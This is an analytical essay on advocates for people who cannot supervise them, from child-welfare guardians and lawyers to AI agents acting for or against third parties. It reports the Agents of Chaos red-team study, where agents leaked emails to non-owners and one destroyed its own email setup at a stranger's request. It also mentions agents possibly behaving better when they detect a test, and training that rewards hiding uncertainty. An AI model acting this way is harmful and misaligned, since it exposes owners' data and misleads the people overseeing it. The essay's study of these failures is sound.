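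Only one study, from 1990, directly compared volunteers with lawyers. It covered 158 cases in a midwestern city, and the volunteers could ask lawyers for advice. Volunteers and lawyers handled similar cases in much the same way, but children with volunteers received more services, spent less time in their own homes and were adopted more often. A 1986 study in Michigan gave special training to lawyers, law students and lay volunteers. The three groups performed so similarly that the researchers merged them. Their cases ended sooner than those of lawyers without the training, although the children moved between foster homes more often. The study covered only 91 cases, so it is weak evidence that training matters more than a law license.

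The most consistent finding was that children with volunteers were more likely to be adopted. Nine of the ten studies that examined adoption found this. Results conflicted for most other outcomes, including permanency, which means leaving foster care for a lasting home with the child's parents, an adoptive family or a guardian. A 1999 study in Nevada found that children with volunteers were more likely to reach permanency, but a 2000 study in Kansas found that they were less likely to.

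The studies disagree partly because they compared different things. Every child in the Kansas study had a lawyer, so the study measured the effect of adding a volunteer. In another state, a volunteer might be the only advocate a child has.

Most studies that looked at services found that volunteers obtained more of them, such as counseling or drug treatment for a parent. More services are often good, but a judge may expect parents to complete all the services the court orders before their child can come home. An unnecessary parenting class can therefore keep a family apart for longer.

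Only two of the 37 studies assigned children to advocates at random. One was a trial in Flint, Michigan. The other, from 1991, gave volunteers to 60 of 122 children in California. Those children were more likely to have a plan to return home rather than stay in long-term custody. The study was small, and the program matched minority families with volunteers of the same ethnic, cultural and language background, so the result may not apply to ordinary programs.

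### Harder cases get volunteers

Without random assignment, a study can easily mistake a difficult case for a bad advocate. This is called selection bias. Suppose a county has 200 children in foster care. In half of the cases, which are straightforward, 80% of the children go home. In the other half, which are difficult, 30% do. The volunteers make no difference to any of this. But the county has only 100 volunteers, and the judge gives most of them to the difficult cases. (These numbers are invented.)

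| | With a volunteer | Without a volunteer |
|---|---|---|
| Straightforward cases | 16 of 20 go home | 64 of 80 go home |
| Difficult cases | 24 of 80 go home | 6 of 20 go home |
| All cases | 40% go home | 70% go home |

Anyone who looked only at the last row would conclude that volunteers keep children away from their parents.

Researchers can try to correct for this with inverse probability weighting. For each child, they estimate the probability *P* that a child with that kind of case would be in the same group, with or without a volunteer, and count the child 1/*P* times. Straightforward cases had a 20% chance of getting a volunteer, so each one with a volunteer counts five times. Difficult cases had an 80% chance, so each one with a volunteer counts 1.25 times. The 16 children with straightforward cases who went home therefore count as 80, and the 24 with difficult cases count as 30.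 Together they make up 110 of a weighted total of 200, or 55%. The same calculation for the children without volunteers also gives 55%, so the apparent harm disappears.

Weighting can correct only for differences that somebody recorded. For example, a judge might assign volunteers to children whose mothers seemed uninterested at the first hearing, which no database records. The weighted comparison would then still be biased, and adding more children would make the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

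Random assignment avoids the problem, but few judges want to draw lots for a child's advocate. The objection is weaker where volunteers are scarce, because a county with volunteers for only half of its children will leave the other half without an advocate anyway. It could draw lots among cases that seem equally difficult.

### 31,754 children in Texas

The best evidence on how judges use volunteers comes from Texas, where *Who gets a CASA volunteer?* studied 32,349 foster children and found that cases with volunteers were more complex and more severe than those without.

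*The Effect of CASA on Child Welfare Permanency Outcomes* (2019), a related study led by Cynthia Osborne of the University of Texas, used inverse probability weighting to compare outcomes for 31,754 children. Osborne and her colleagues describe it as the largest and most rigorous study of its kind. After weighting, children with CASA volunteers had lower odds of reaching permanency. They were less likely to return to their parents, but more likely to be adopted if they did not return. If they were neither reunited nor adopted, they were less likely to have a relative become their guardian.

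Kathleen LaValle, who runs Dallas CASA, published a reply that quotes the percentages for each group and compares them with her own program's.

| | Texas, with a volunteer | Texas, without | Dallas CASA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned to parents | 29.1% | 31.6% | 34.8% |
| Adopted | 31.1% | 28.4% | 20.4% |
| Relative became guardian | 30.5% | 31.8% | 34.0% |
| No permanency | 9.3% | 8.2% | 4.6% |

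The differences between the first two columns are small, as LaValle points out, but they could still matter in a large state. About 56% of the children in the study had volunteers, so if volunteers caused the whole gap in the first row, roughly 440 fewer children went home as a result.

LaValle's best objection concerns cases that were still open when the study ended. She says the researchers counted these children as having no permanency, although some had relatives preparing to adopt them. Difficult cases probably take longer, so this would make the volunteers look worse. The gap in the last row is only about one percentage point, and a slightly higher share of open cases could account for all of it.

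She also argues that some differences between the groups remained after weighting, which the study acknowledges is likely. The children with volunteers were older, and more of them had been through earlier investigations and removals. Weighting can adjust for these recorded differences, but children who differ this much in their records probably differ in unrecorded ways too.

Her claim that volunteers don't determine outcomes, because judges do, is harder to assess. Judges do make the decision, but federal law requires a GAL to make recommendations to the court, and these would be of little use if they never affected a decision. The study would have been more informative if it had recorded what the volunteers recommended. If they usually recommended adoption and judges usually agreed, volunteers probably contributed to the result, but something else must explain it if they usually recommended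 a return home.

LaValle's figures don't show that Dallas volunteers do better. They cover only closed cases and leave out children who are still waiting. Dallas CASA also serves more than nine in ten of the county's children in care, so its volunteers get easy cases as well as hard ones.

LaValle adds that a volunteer may be the only reliable adult in a frightened child's life, and that no database records this. I think this is her most important point, but it doesn't show how often volunteers provide that support. The Texas study makes it hard to believe that volunteers greatly improve a child's chances of a permanent home, though it doesn't establish that they harm children.

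### Adoption isn't always a success

Ruby might go home, or her aunt or foster family might adopt her. A study of permanency would count each of these outcomes as the same success, even if Ruby went home and her father beat her again a month later.

Researchers can report each outcome separately, as the Texas study did, but someone still has to decide which outcome is better, and that depends on the advocate's mandate. Ruby wants to go home, so a client-directed attorney who argues for this is doing the job well even if the judge refuses. A study that measured success by returns home would count the case as a failure for the attorney, and one that used adoptions might credit the attorney for an adoption the attorney had opposed.

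People can accept every number in the nine studies linking volunteers to adoption and still disagree about whether the results are good news. The results are encouraging to those who think courts send too many children back to dangerous parents, and worrying to those who think courts break up too many families.

| Mandate | What a good advocate would achieve | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Expressed wishes | The judge hears a good case for what the child wants | Ask the child and the advocate separately what the child wanted |
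| Substituted judgment | The advocate argues for what the child would choose if able | Ask the child years later, though growing up in one home will affect the answer |
| Best interests | The judge gets sound advice about the child's welfare | Compare the advocate's forecasts with later abuse, health and schooling |

QIC-ChildRep's *Children's Justice* raises a more basic objection to judging lawyers by outcomes the state wants. (QIC-ChildRep was a federally funded center at the University of Michigan Law School that worked to improve how lawyers represent children.) An adult facing prison gets a lawyer whether or not the lawyer is likely to win, and nobody evaluates defense lawyers by whether they save the state money. In QIC-ChildRep's view, a child who may lose their family has the same claim to a lawyer, and any improvement in outcomes is "bonus points".

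This is a good argument for giving children lawyers, but it doesn't help a court identify good ones or a legislature choose between paying for lawyers and drug treatment for parents. QIC-ChildRep evidently recognized this, because it ran two randomized trials that measured outcomes.

### Training lawyers in Georgia and Washington

The larger trial randomized lawyers instead of children. *Evaluation of the QIC-ChildRep Best Practices Model Training for Attorneys Representing Children* (Orlebeke, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) covers 146 lawyers in Georgia and 118 in Washington State, who together represented 4,274 children. The researchers randomly chose which lawyers in each court district received the training. Court staff then assigned children to lawyers using a list that alternated between trained and untrained lawyers.

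The training began with two days on six skills. One was assessing whether a child is safe, and another was "entering the child's world", which includes learning how trauma affects children and how to interview them. For about two and a half years after that, the lawyers could attend group meetings and talk to a coach every quarter. The control group practiced as usual.

The table shows how much faster children with trained lawyers left foster care for a lasting home.

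| | Washington | Georgia |
|---|---|---|
| First three years in care | 16% faster | 17% faster |
| First six months only | 40% faster | 20% faster |
| Six months to three years | 2% faster | 15% faster |

Only the 40% figure was statistically significant. The researchers also found no clear effect in either state on how often children moved or went to live with relatives, so one test in ten reached the usual 5% threshold. If the training did nothing and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. The tests overlap, so the real chance is somewhat lower, but a single significant result in ten is still weak evidence that the training worked.

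However, the trained lawyers did better on all six figures in the table, and the researchers warn that the trial was too small to detect small effects. They suggest that a good lawyer may make the most difference early on, when it is clear that a child should go home and the child wants to. About half of the children were still in care when the study ended, so it may have missed later effects.

The trial also shows why it is risky to judge advocates by how much they do. Trained lawyers in Georgia reported meeting their clients more often, contacting more people and arguing for more services, but their clients didn't leave care significantly faster. Trained lawyers in Washington reported far fewer changes, yet theirs was the only group with a significant result. The lawyers were also describing their own work, and two days of training in how to develop a theory of the case may have made them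 more likely to report spending time on one.

The oddest result was that trained lawyers reported less agreement between their arguments in court and the child's wishes than untrained lawyers did, with an odds ratio of 0.60. For example, if 80% of untrained lawyers reported close agreement, about 71% of trained ones would. Washington lawyers are client-directed, and QIC-ChildRep had expected the training to make them better at arguing for what children wanted.

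QIC-ChildRep calls the margin significant, but the result met only a looser standard (*p* < 0.1), and the researchers had tested 49 opinions and behaviors, so it may be chance. QIC-ChildRep offers several possible explanations if the margin is real. Lawyers who had learned about trauma may have been less willing to take a frightened child's request at face value. They may have talked some children into a different position. Or lawyers in both groups may have departed from children's wishes equally often, but the trained ones were more likely to notice and admit it.

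If the first explanation is right, the training made lawyers worse at a client-directed job, though it may have made some children safer. If the last is right, the training made lawyers more honest, and a court that ranked them by their own answers would penalize the honest ones. Asking the children would have helped show which explanation is right, but the survey went only to the lawyers.

### Adding a social worker in Flint

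QIC-ChildRep's other trial tested whether lawyers do better with a social worker's help. According to the study's data guide, NDACAN's *The Flint Multidisciplinary Team (MDT) Study*, it involved two social workers and five lawyers who served as GALs. The 409 children were randomly assigned either to a lawyer working with a social worker or to a lawyer alone.

The same lawyers handled both kinds of case, so a difference in results couldn't come from one group having better lawyers. The lawyers might have picked up ideas from the social workers and used them in their other cases, but that would have made the benefit look smaller than it was.

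QIC-ChildRep's *The Flint MDT Study* reports that more of the teams' cases ended at or before the hearing where a judge decides whether the abuse or neglect happened. Children with a team were more likely to live with relatives at some point and less likely to live with unrelated foster parents, and the child welfare agency filed fewer petitions to end their parents' rights. According to the report, the social workers got families assessments and services early and built better relations with the agency.

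This is the strongest evidence so far that changing how advocates work can change what happens to children. But it comes from one office in one city, and the outcomes measured still reflect a particular view of what children need. Dismissing a case early is good for children who are safe at home, but it can leave others in danger, so a court that copied Flint would also want to track new reports of abuse. The report also notes that the teams needed to protect clients' confidentiality better. A child could be harmed if something told in confidence reached the agency.

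### Lawyers for every child in two Washington counties

Both trials compared one kind of legal representation with another. Washington's legislature wanted to know whether having a lawyer was better than not having one. From September 2017 to August 2019, the state gave a trained, client-directed lawyer to every child who entered care in Grant and Lewis counties, 434 children in all.

The Washington State Center for Court Research compared them with children in Douglas and Whatcom counties, where most children had no lawyer, and with children in all four counties during the previous two years. The method, difference-in-differences, subtracts one change from another:

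effect = (change in the pilot counties) − (change in the comparison counties)

If the rate of returns home rose by 10 percentage points in the pilot counties and by 4 points in the others, the method's estimate of the lawyers' effect would be 6 points.

*Evaluation of the Washington State Dependent Child Legal Representation Program* (2021) estimated that children in the pilot were 45% more likely to return to their parents. They moved between placements 30% less often and changed schools 65% less often, not counting ordinary moves such as starting middle school.

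These effects are much larger than those in the Georgia and Washington trial, which is plausible because having a lawyer at all may make more difference than having a trained one. But the counties were not chosen at random, and there were only two. If Lewis County got a new judge in 2018 who tended to send children home, that judge's effect would be mistaken for the lawyers'. The center got similar results with a different set of comparison counties, which makes it less likely that a poor choice of comparison explains the effects, but doesn't rule out a change within Lewis County such as a new judge.

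Calling the pilot a success also assumes that children should go home when possible. An earlier project in Palm Beach County, Florida, gave foster children lawyers, and its evaluators presented more adoptions and long-term custody as a success. The Washington evaluators estimated that lawyers would save the state money, mostly because fewer adoptions would mean fewer subsidies, which the state pays until adopted children grow up. A legislature that liked the pilot for this reason would be judging the children's lawyers by how much money they save the state.

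Half of the children in the pilot were younger than four and a half when they entered care. Most of them could have told a lawyer very little about where they should live, so the rise in returns home can't show that judges had started to hear what children wanted.

The center first tried to survey children aged 12 and over, but the rules on getting a guardian's consent were so difficult that only four completed the survey. It then identified 21 former clients who had turned 18. Several were unreachable, some didn't reply, and three made appointments but didn't keep them. Two gave interviews, but the center discarded one because the young person gave conflicting accounts, at one point claiming never to have had a lawyer.

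The remaining interview was with J, who entered care at 14. He liked his lawyer, who called before hearings to ask whether he wanted her to say anything, and who had his mother's visits moved closer to him when his grades were falling. His account is good evidence that his lawyer served him well, but he was also the client who answered the phone and turned up, so his experience may not be typical.

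In 2021 the legislature decided to expand the program statewide, providing lawyers for children aged eight and older and for younger children whose parents may lose parental rights. By October 2025 the program had served about 3,220 children in 20 of the state's 39 counties, according to Partners for Our Children's *Evaluation of the Washington State Children's Representation Program 2025* (2025). The legislature has paused further expansion until 2030 for budget reasons.

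Partners for Our Children, a University of Washington research center, expected to report on outcomes by summer 2026, but in late November its list of reports still had no results for the statewide program. The results will have the same problem as the Texas study. The counties that went first had no policy of giving children lawyers or had large racial disparities in who entered care, so they may differ from the counties still waiting.

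Ten young people who had been in foster care advised on what to measure. They cared about placements and grades, but also about whether a child felt heard and knew what was happening in court. One suggested asking the child and the lawyer separately what the child had wanted the judge to hear, and checking whether their answers matched. This would have been a better test of the trained Washington lawyers than asking only the lawyers. But the evaluation plan relies on a survey of lawyers to measure how much children take part in court.

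### A market in which nobody noticed the worse agent

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) shows that surveys may reveal little about how well a company's AI agent serves people, even when those people are adults who can answer for themselves.

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, recruited 69 of its employees and gave each $100 to spend. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. An AI agent then represented each employee in an online market, where the agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals without checking with anyone. In the market where employees afterward exchanged the actual goods, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

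The company ran the same market four times in parallel. In two versions, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller, weaker model, instead. Nobody knew which model they had.

In the mixed markets, people with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. Across all four markets, Opus sellers got $2.68 more than Haiku sellers for the same item, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. These differences are substantial given the median price of $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, and Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

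The employees then rated how fair each deal was on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku averaged 4.06. They were slightly more satisfied with Opus's deals, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

This is partly because a deal can be fair without being the best available. An old bike that needs repair has no obvious price, so $38 and $65 can both seem reasonable. People also rated the deals their agents made, so they were unlikely to notice the two extra deals a better agent would have found. Rosa would have the same trouble judging her savings account, which seems good until she hears about a better one.

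The ranking results are less clear. Before they learned which market was real, the employees saw what they had bought and sold in each of the four and ranked the results. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 preferred the Haiku one. This could easily be chance, but the group was so small that even a split of 19 to 9 would not have been statistically significant. So people may have had some sense of which result was better when they could compare the two, but real customers can rarely make that comparison.

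The employees' instructions didn't make much difference either. Some employees told their agents to bargain hard, but once the researchers accounted for higher asking prices, these agents did no better than the others. So someone with a weak agent couldn't easily make up for it with better instructions.

Anthropic calls this a pilot with self-selected participants. They were Anthropic employees who were spending the company's money and mostly trading cheap things with colleagues. One told Claude that being nice mattered more than haggling, so a lower price might not have been a worse result for him. People would probably examine an offer for their house more carefully. Anthropic also sells both models, and the result gives customers a reason to pay for the stronger one. Newer models have since replaced both, and nobody knows whether the gap between strong and weak agents has grown or shrunk.

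Still, the experiment could detect a difference that its participants missed, because it ran the same market with different agents. An independent tester could do the same for Rosa by giving her request to ten savings agents and publishing the rate each one finds. The results would be misleading if the agents recognized the test and behaved better than usual. Agents that explain medical treatments would be harder to rank, because the tester would first have to decide how to weigh a longer life against a more comfortable one.

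## What an AI system owes to people who are not its users

Comparing ten savings agents would show which one finds Rosa the best rate. A similar comparison of agents that sell used cars would rank first whichever got the highest prices, even by lying to the buyers. The buyers are third parties, who didn't choose the agent and can't instruct or dismiss it.

An AI system might owe a third party up to three duties. The weakest is to avoid harming or deceiving them. A stronger duty is to give their interests some weight. The strongest is to represent them, which means trying to get what is best for them, as a guardian ad litem does for a child.

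### Selling a car to Harold

Suppose Dana asks an AI agent to sell her old hatchback. She would accept $7,000 but wants as much as she can get, and she has told the agent that the gearbox slips on cold mornings. Harold, who is 82, answers the ad. He needs a car to drive his wife to hospital appointments and would pay up to $9,000 for one in good condition.

If the agent only has to avoid harming or deceiving Harold, it can ask for $9,000 and keep Dana's lowest price secret, but it can't tell him that the faulty gearbox is fine or invent another buyer to hurry him. If the brakes were failing, it would have to warn him without being asked, because he could be killed. It is less clear whether the agent may keep quiet about the gearbox, since silence about a known fault can mislead a buyer as effectively as a lie.

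An agent that gives Harold's interests some weight would also look for ways to help him that cost Dana little. Say it counts each dollar of benefit to Harold as *w* dollars, where *w* is between 0 and 1. It will then do him a favor when

*w* × (benefit to Harold) > (cost to Dana)

The table shows how large *w* has to be for three possible favors. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Cost to Dana | Benefit to Harold | *w* must exceed |
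|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the car until Saturday so his daughter can see it | $20 | $300 | 0.07 |
| Mention the gearbox without being asked | $1,500 | $2,000 | 0.75 |
| Take $1,000 off the price | $1,000 | $1,000 | 1 |

If Harold knew about the gearbox, he would pay at most $7,500 instead of $9,000, and he would avoid $500 in towing and missed appointments. An agent with a *w* of 0.1 would hold the car until Saturday but wouldn't mention the gearbox. No agent with a *w* below 1 would lower the price just to benefit Harold, because a discount only moves money from Dana to him. If Harold is much poorer than Dana, though, $1,000 might matter more to him, and the agent could give it more weight. So a developer who tells an agent to consider third parties leaves much of its behavior undecided.

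An agent that represented Harold would do a different job. It would ask what he needs, compare Dana's car with others nearby, find out about the gearbox and try to pay $7,000. It might even tell him that taxis to the hospital would be cheaper than any car.

### What agency law requires

If Dana hired a human broker, the broker would owe Harold the weakest of the three duties. American law generally holds agents personally responsible for their own wrongs, so a broker who lied about the gearbox would be responsible even if Dana had ordered the lie. Riedl and Desai write that a principal's authority never overrides the law.

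Agency law also encourages agents to reveal whom they are acting for. Harold can then decide whether to do business with that person, and he knows whom to pursue if the deal goes wrong. He might be happy to buy from Dana but not from a dealer with terrible reviews. Riedl and Desai point out that computer scientists have mostly overlooked this, because their standard model of an agent includes the user and the programmer but not the people the agent deals with.

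The law doesn't make the broker represent Harold, because the broker owes loyalty to Dana. Riedl and Desai describe an agent who has $10,000 to buy 100 widgets and finds them for $9,000. The agent can't pocket the difference, because everything the agent does in the job must benefit the principal. For the same reason, Dana's broker can't give Harold $1,000 of her money just because he seems nice. Harold also never agreed to have the broker act for him and has no control over the broker, so they don't meet the basic conditions for an agency relationship.

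In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) argue against simply applying these rules to software. They treat agency law as a list of harms to avoid and ask how engineers could prevent each one. For example, even if penalties don't deter a bot, a shop's computer system might stop it from exceeding its authority by rejecting the order.

Courts can also hold a company to promises made by its software. Desai and Riedl mention Air Canada, which a Canadian tribunal held liable after its customer-service chatbot promised a passenger a lower price than the airline wanted to offer. This helps a third party who has a record of the promise and can find the company. Harold could save a message saying that the gearbox was fine, but he would have nothing to save if the agent had never mentioned the gearbox.

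### What developers tell their models

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a long document about how their models should behave, and both documents deal with third parties.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values that Anthropic trains its Claude models to have. It distinguishes Claude's principals, on whose behalf Claude should act, from "those whose interests Claude should give weight to", such as third parties in a conversation. One of its examples is a translator, who works for the person who asked for the translation and not for the other person in the conversation. In a negotiation, Claude should be "honest and considerate toward the other party" without "representing their interests".

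"Honest" refers to the duty not to deceive, and "considerate" to the duty to give the other party's interests some weight. The last phrase expressly rules out representation. Askell and colleagues also generally rank avoiding harmful actions above being helpful, so Dana's wish for a good price shouldn't justify selling Harold a car with failing brakes. But "considerate" could mean a *w* of 0.1 or 0.8, so two people could read the same instruction and disagree about whether Claude should mention the gearbox.

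OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the document is now organized around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes them. Minimizing harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, and honesty includes being truthful about what the model knows. These two requirements belong to the weakest duty. Care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected, which is closer to giving their interests weight.

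OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation of its approach. But OpenAI, the developers who build products with the model, and the users are the ones who direct it. Harold isn't one of them, so faithfulness to their intent doesn't give him a representative.

The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a new rule that GPT "should treat the side effects of its actions as real", even when the task looks like a test. This matters for third parties because a model that assumed Harold was part of a simulation might see no harm in cheating him.

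Another change may weaken their protection. OpenAI has moved the principle that a model should control and communicate its side effects from root level, where users can't change it, to user level, where they can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets this, though he reports an AI model's opinion that it changes little in practice because users could already do much the same. Still, a third party can't rely on a protection that the user can switch off, since the user is often the person who gains from the harm. The principle might not help Harold at either level, because from Dana's point of view his paying $9,000 is the purpose of the sale and not a side effect.

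| | Human broker | Claude | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not to harm or deceive | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| To give interests some weight | Not generally | Yes, by being "considerate" | Yes, as part of "care" |
| To represent | No | No | Not under its five values |

The two companies' documents, then, require more of their models than agency law requires of a broker. But a broker who lies can lose money, while these documents describe the behavior the companies hope to produce by training. Anthropic concedes that Claude might not always live up to its constitution, which also doesn't fully fit some of the company's specialized models. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), OpenAI likewise writes that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

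OpenAI also lists manipulation by third parties as a main source of risk. An agent has to protect people like Harold from harm while watching for buyers who are trying to trick it.

### Agents and people who didn't own them

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes how six AI agents dealt with both owners and strangers. Each agent had an owner, who set it up and controlled its permissions. Each ran on its own virtual computer, with email, long-term memory, permission to run commands and access to Discord, a group-chat service. Two agents used Claude Opus 4.6 and four used Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them misbehave, often by approaching them as non-owners.

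Many failures came from agents obeying the wrong person. They carried out most harmless-looking requests from non-owners, such as listing and transferring files, even when this did nothing for the owner. One researcher told an agent called Ash that he was running out of time and needed a list of recent emails. Ash gave him 124 records, mostly unrelated to him, and then the full text of nine messages. Another agent, Jarvis, refused to reveal a Social Security number in an email, but when asked for the whole email, handed it over with the number still in it.

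These disclosures hurt the owners and could also have hurt the people who had written to them. Someone who emails Dana doesn't expect her agent to show the message to a stranger.

Other failures came from trying too hard to please a third party. A researcher named Natalie told Ash a made-up password, asked it to keep it secret, and then asked it to delete the email containing it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so after she approved a more drastic solution, it wiped its own email setup and lost access to its mail. The message was still in the mailbox on the provider's website, and Ash's owner had to reinstall everything.

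Ash also published a post that named six researchers without asking them. One of them, Alex, complained that this violated his privacy. Ash offered to remove his name, which would have been a sensible remedy, but Alex rejected the offer and kept demanding more. Ash deleted all the researchers' names from its memory files, agreed to leave the chat server and stopped answering people who had nothing to do with the dispute. It refused to show Alex its whole main memory file, and it first offered to erase that file but then refused. When the owner told Ash it could throw out anyone who wanted it gone, Ash immediately agreed to stay.

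Ash broke the weakest duty when it published the names. Its response to Alex shows a problem with the duty to give weight, because an agent that responds to people's distress also responds to people who fake it. A buyer less honest than Harold could tell Dana's agent that he was old, ill and nearly broke, and the agent would have to rely largely on his word to estimate how much he would benefit. Human sellers hear such stories too, but once buyers found one that worked on an AI agent, they could use it on every copy.

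Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that certain failures can happen, which takes only one example. They did not try to measure how often agents fail. They had asked people to break an early-stage system whose scheduled tasks often didn't run, and both models they tested have newer successors. The agents resisted some attacks. For example, they declined to help fake an email, and one refused to arrange a meeting with its owner for a researcher it found suspicious, though it gave away the owner's private email address in the process.

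A more important limit for Harold is that most of the attacks came from strangers who wanted something from the owner's agent. The experiment provides much less evidence about what an agent does when its owner wants to cheat an honest stranger.

### Why Dana's agent can't also represent Harold

Suppose Dana's agent has told Harold about the gearbox. He will now pay up to $7,500 and Dana will accept $7,000, so any price in between suits them both. The agent should try to get $7,500 if it represents Dana and to pay $7,000 if it represents Harold.

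The agent also knows Dana's lowest price. If it tells Harold, he will offer $7,000, and Dana may lose $500 because she confided in her own agent. If it doesn't tell him, it withholds the fact that would help him most. A more intelligent or better-intentioned agent would face the same conflict, because it couldn't both tell Harold the price and keep it secret from him.

The agent could split the difference by proposing $7,250. That may be fair, but the agent would then be a mediator, and neither Dana nor Harold would have anyone arguing for them. Many American states similarly let one real-estate agent act for both buyer and seller if both consent. That agent typically can't tell either of them how far the other would go on price.

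If Harold should have a representative, it has to be someone other than Dana's agent, just as a child in court may need a different lawyer from the parents. Telling Dana's agent to be nicer won't give Harold a representative, but that doesn't establish that he should have one.

The separate advocate could be another AI system. Askell and colleagues imagine Claude negotiating on one person's behalf with an agent that represents someone else, and that agent might be another copy of Claude. Two copies could keep Dana's and Harold's secrets apart if they had separate instructions and memories. But if the company that ran both took a commission on each completed sale, both copies might push for a deal even when Harold would do better to walk away.

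Anthropic's experimental market tested AI advocates on both sides, but not advocates for third parties, because everyone had volunteered and told their own agent what they wanted. Its results suggest that Harold's advocate would need to be about as good as Dana's. The AI characters invented for the student assembly spoke for people who hadn't asked them to, but they couldn't bargain or refuse an offer.

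### Cost, appointment and simpler protections

One objection to separate advocates is that they cost money. Suppose one used car in 20 has a fault like Dana's, and an advocate would always find it. Buyers would gain $2,000 per faulty car, or an average of $100 per sale. But $1,500 of the $2,000 would come from the seller, so buyers and sellers together would gain only $25 per sale.

An AI advocate is worth having on either measure if it costs $2 to run, but on neither if it has to send a mechanic who charges $150. Cheap software therefore doesn't settle the question, because it can't detect a gearbox that slips on cold mornings. However, the weakest duty, to answer honestly, makes representation much cheaper, because Harold's advocate can ask Dana's agent about the gearbox instead of sending a mechanic.

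Somebody also has to appoint the advocate. The company behind Dana's agent could supply one, but it would have the same reason as Imerys to prefer a weak negotiator. The website that carries the advertisement could offer one to every buyer, though it may earn more when cars sell. Harold could pick his own, which is probably best for him, but he would then be an ordinary user with the usual problems of judging an agent's work.

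Harold may not want any of this. He is 82, but he may have bought cars for sixty years and know more about gearboxes than Dana does. Assigning him an advocate because of his age would be insulting, and Dana's agent would have to guess from a few messages whether he needed one. If he seemed confused, the agent could suggest that he bring his daughter on Saturday. That would cost Dana about $20 and wouldn't require anyone to decide that Harold is incompetent.

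The best argument against separate advocates is that most people can manage without one if the other side is honest. Harold can ask about faults, have a mechanic look at the car, compare prices and buy something else. An agent that answers truthfully and gives him time to think removes most of the danger, even though it is still trying to get $7,500 from him. Requiring a second agent for every secondhand sale would mostly add delay.

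This reply works only if somebody can discover that the agent lied, and if the third party can ask questions and refuse the deal. Harold may not discover the lie until the first cold morning. If companies had to keep their agents' messages, he could then prove what the agent told him and what information it had at the time. The diner who lost a table to a reservation bot could neither ask questions nor refuse, since nobody told them that the bot existed. If Harold had dementia like Walter's, he might be unable to use an honest answer.

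People in these positions have the strongest claim to a separate advocate, especially when they could lose a home or their savings, but they are also the hardest to provide one for. A court or a relative can appoint an advocate for someone with dementia, but when a bot books a restaurant table, nobody knows which of the many people who might have wanted it lost out. A rule limiting how many tables a bot may book would probably protect diners better than an advocate would.

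A marketplace could test how much separate advocates help buyers. It could randomly assign buyers to deal with a selling agent given no special instructions, one told to volunteer known faults, or one told to volunteer known faults while an AI advocate helps the buyer. It would compare what the buyers paid and how many later found faults the seller had known about. If the advocate made little difference once the selling agent was honest, the money would be better spent on checking that selling agents tell the truth.

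## Does the comparison with guardians hold for AI?

Giving Harold an advocate of his own would copy what courts already do for children. Borrowing a remedy like this makes sense only if AI advocates fail in roughly the way GALs do. The argument that they do runs as follows:

1. GALs and AI systems both act for people who cannot supervise them.
2. When human advocates fail, the main cause is how someone chose, paid and checked them. Bad character matters less.
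3. AI advocates work under similar arrangements.
4. So remedies that help with human advocates should also help with AI.

### Can users supervise an AI after all?

Ruby can't replace her guardian ad litem, but Rosa can complain about her savings agent, ask another agent the same question, or cancel the service. If those options were enough to protect people like Rosa, AI advocates would need no more supervision than ordinary consumer services such as restaurants.

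Comparing agents helps only if the second one makes different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time, against 33% if they had guessed at random. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when different companies had built them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. So if Rosa's agent misreads a tax rule, the next agent may misread it the same way, and she will be more confident in the wrong reading.

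The objection still holds for tasks whose results users can check. Someone who asks for the next train to Boston will find out at the station whether the agent was right. But Rosa can't see the account her agent left out, a patient can't switch away from the assistant the hospital picked, and a third party has no agent to switch from. Whether the comparison with guardians applies therefore depends on the task as well as the person. A retired banker might easily supervise a savings agent but be no better than anyone else at supervising a medical one.

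### Bad arrangements or bad people?

Most of the guardians in GAO's report were plainly dishonest, which suggests that character matters a lot. There is also little evidence that changing how advocates are chosen or paid would help, because the child-representation trials tested training and teamwork instead.

A defender of the argument can reply that screening is itself an arrangement. A court that checks criminal records keeps out an armed robber without improving anyone's character. The Flint trial also supports the argument, because the lawyers' characters can't explain why they got different results when a social worker helped them.

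The evidence that arrangements matter is stronger for AI than for guardians. The experiments with sponsored books and flights showed that a company's instructions can easily make a model put the company ahead of the customer. They don't show that a good arrangement would fix this, and telling a model to put the customer first didn't reliably help.

### An advocate that earns no fee

Many of the rules for GALs deal with financial temptations, such as the hope of getting more appointments. These temptations also exist with AI. The system itself has no income to protect, but its developer and deployer earn money, and they train it and write its instructions.

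The objection that training can leave a system with aims nobody intended is harder to answer. Suppose a developer trains a savings agent by rewarding it whenever customers rate its advice highly. Customers prefer confident advice, so the training may produce an agent that hides uncertainty. Banning commissions would not prevent this, because the problem comes from the training reward.

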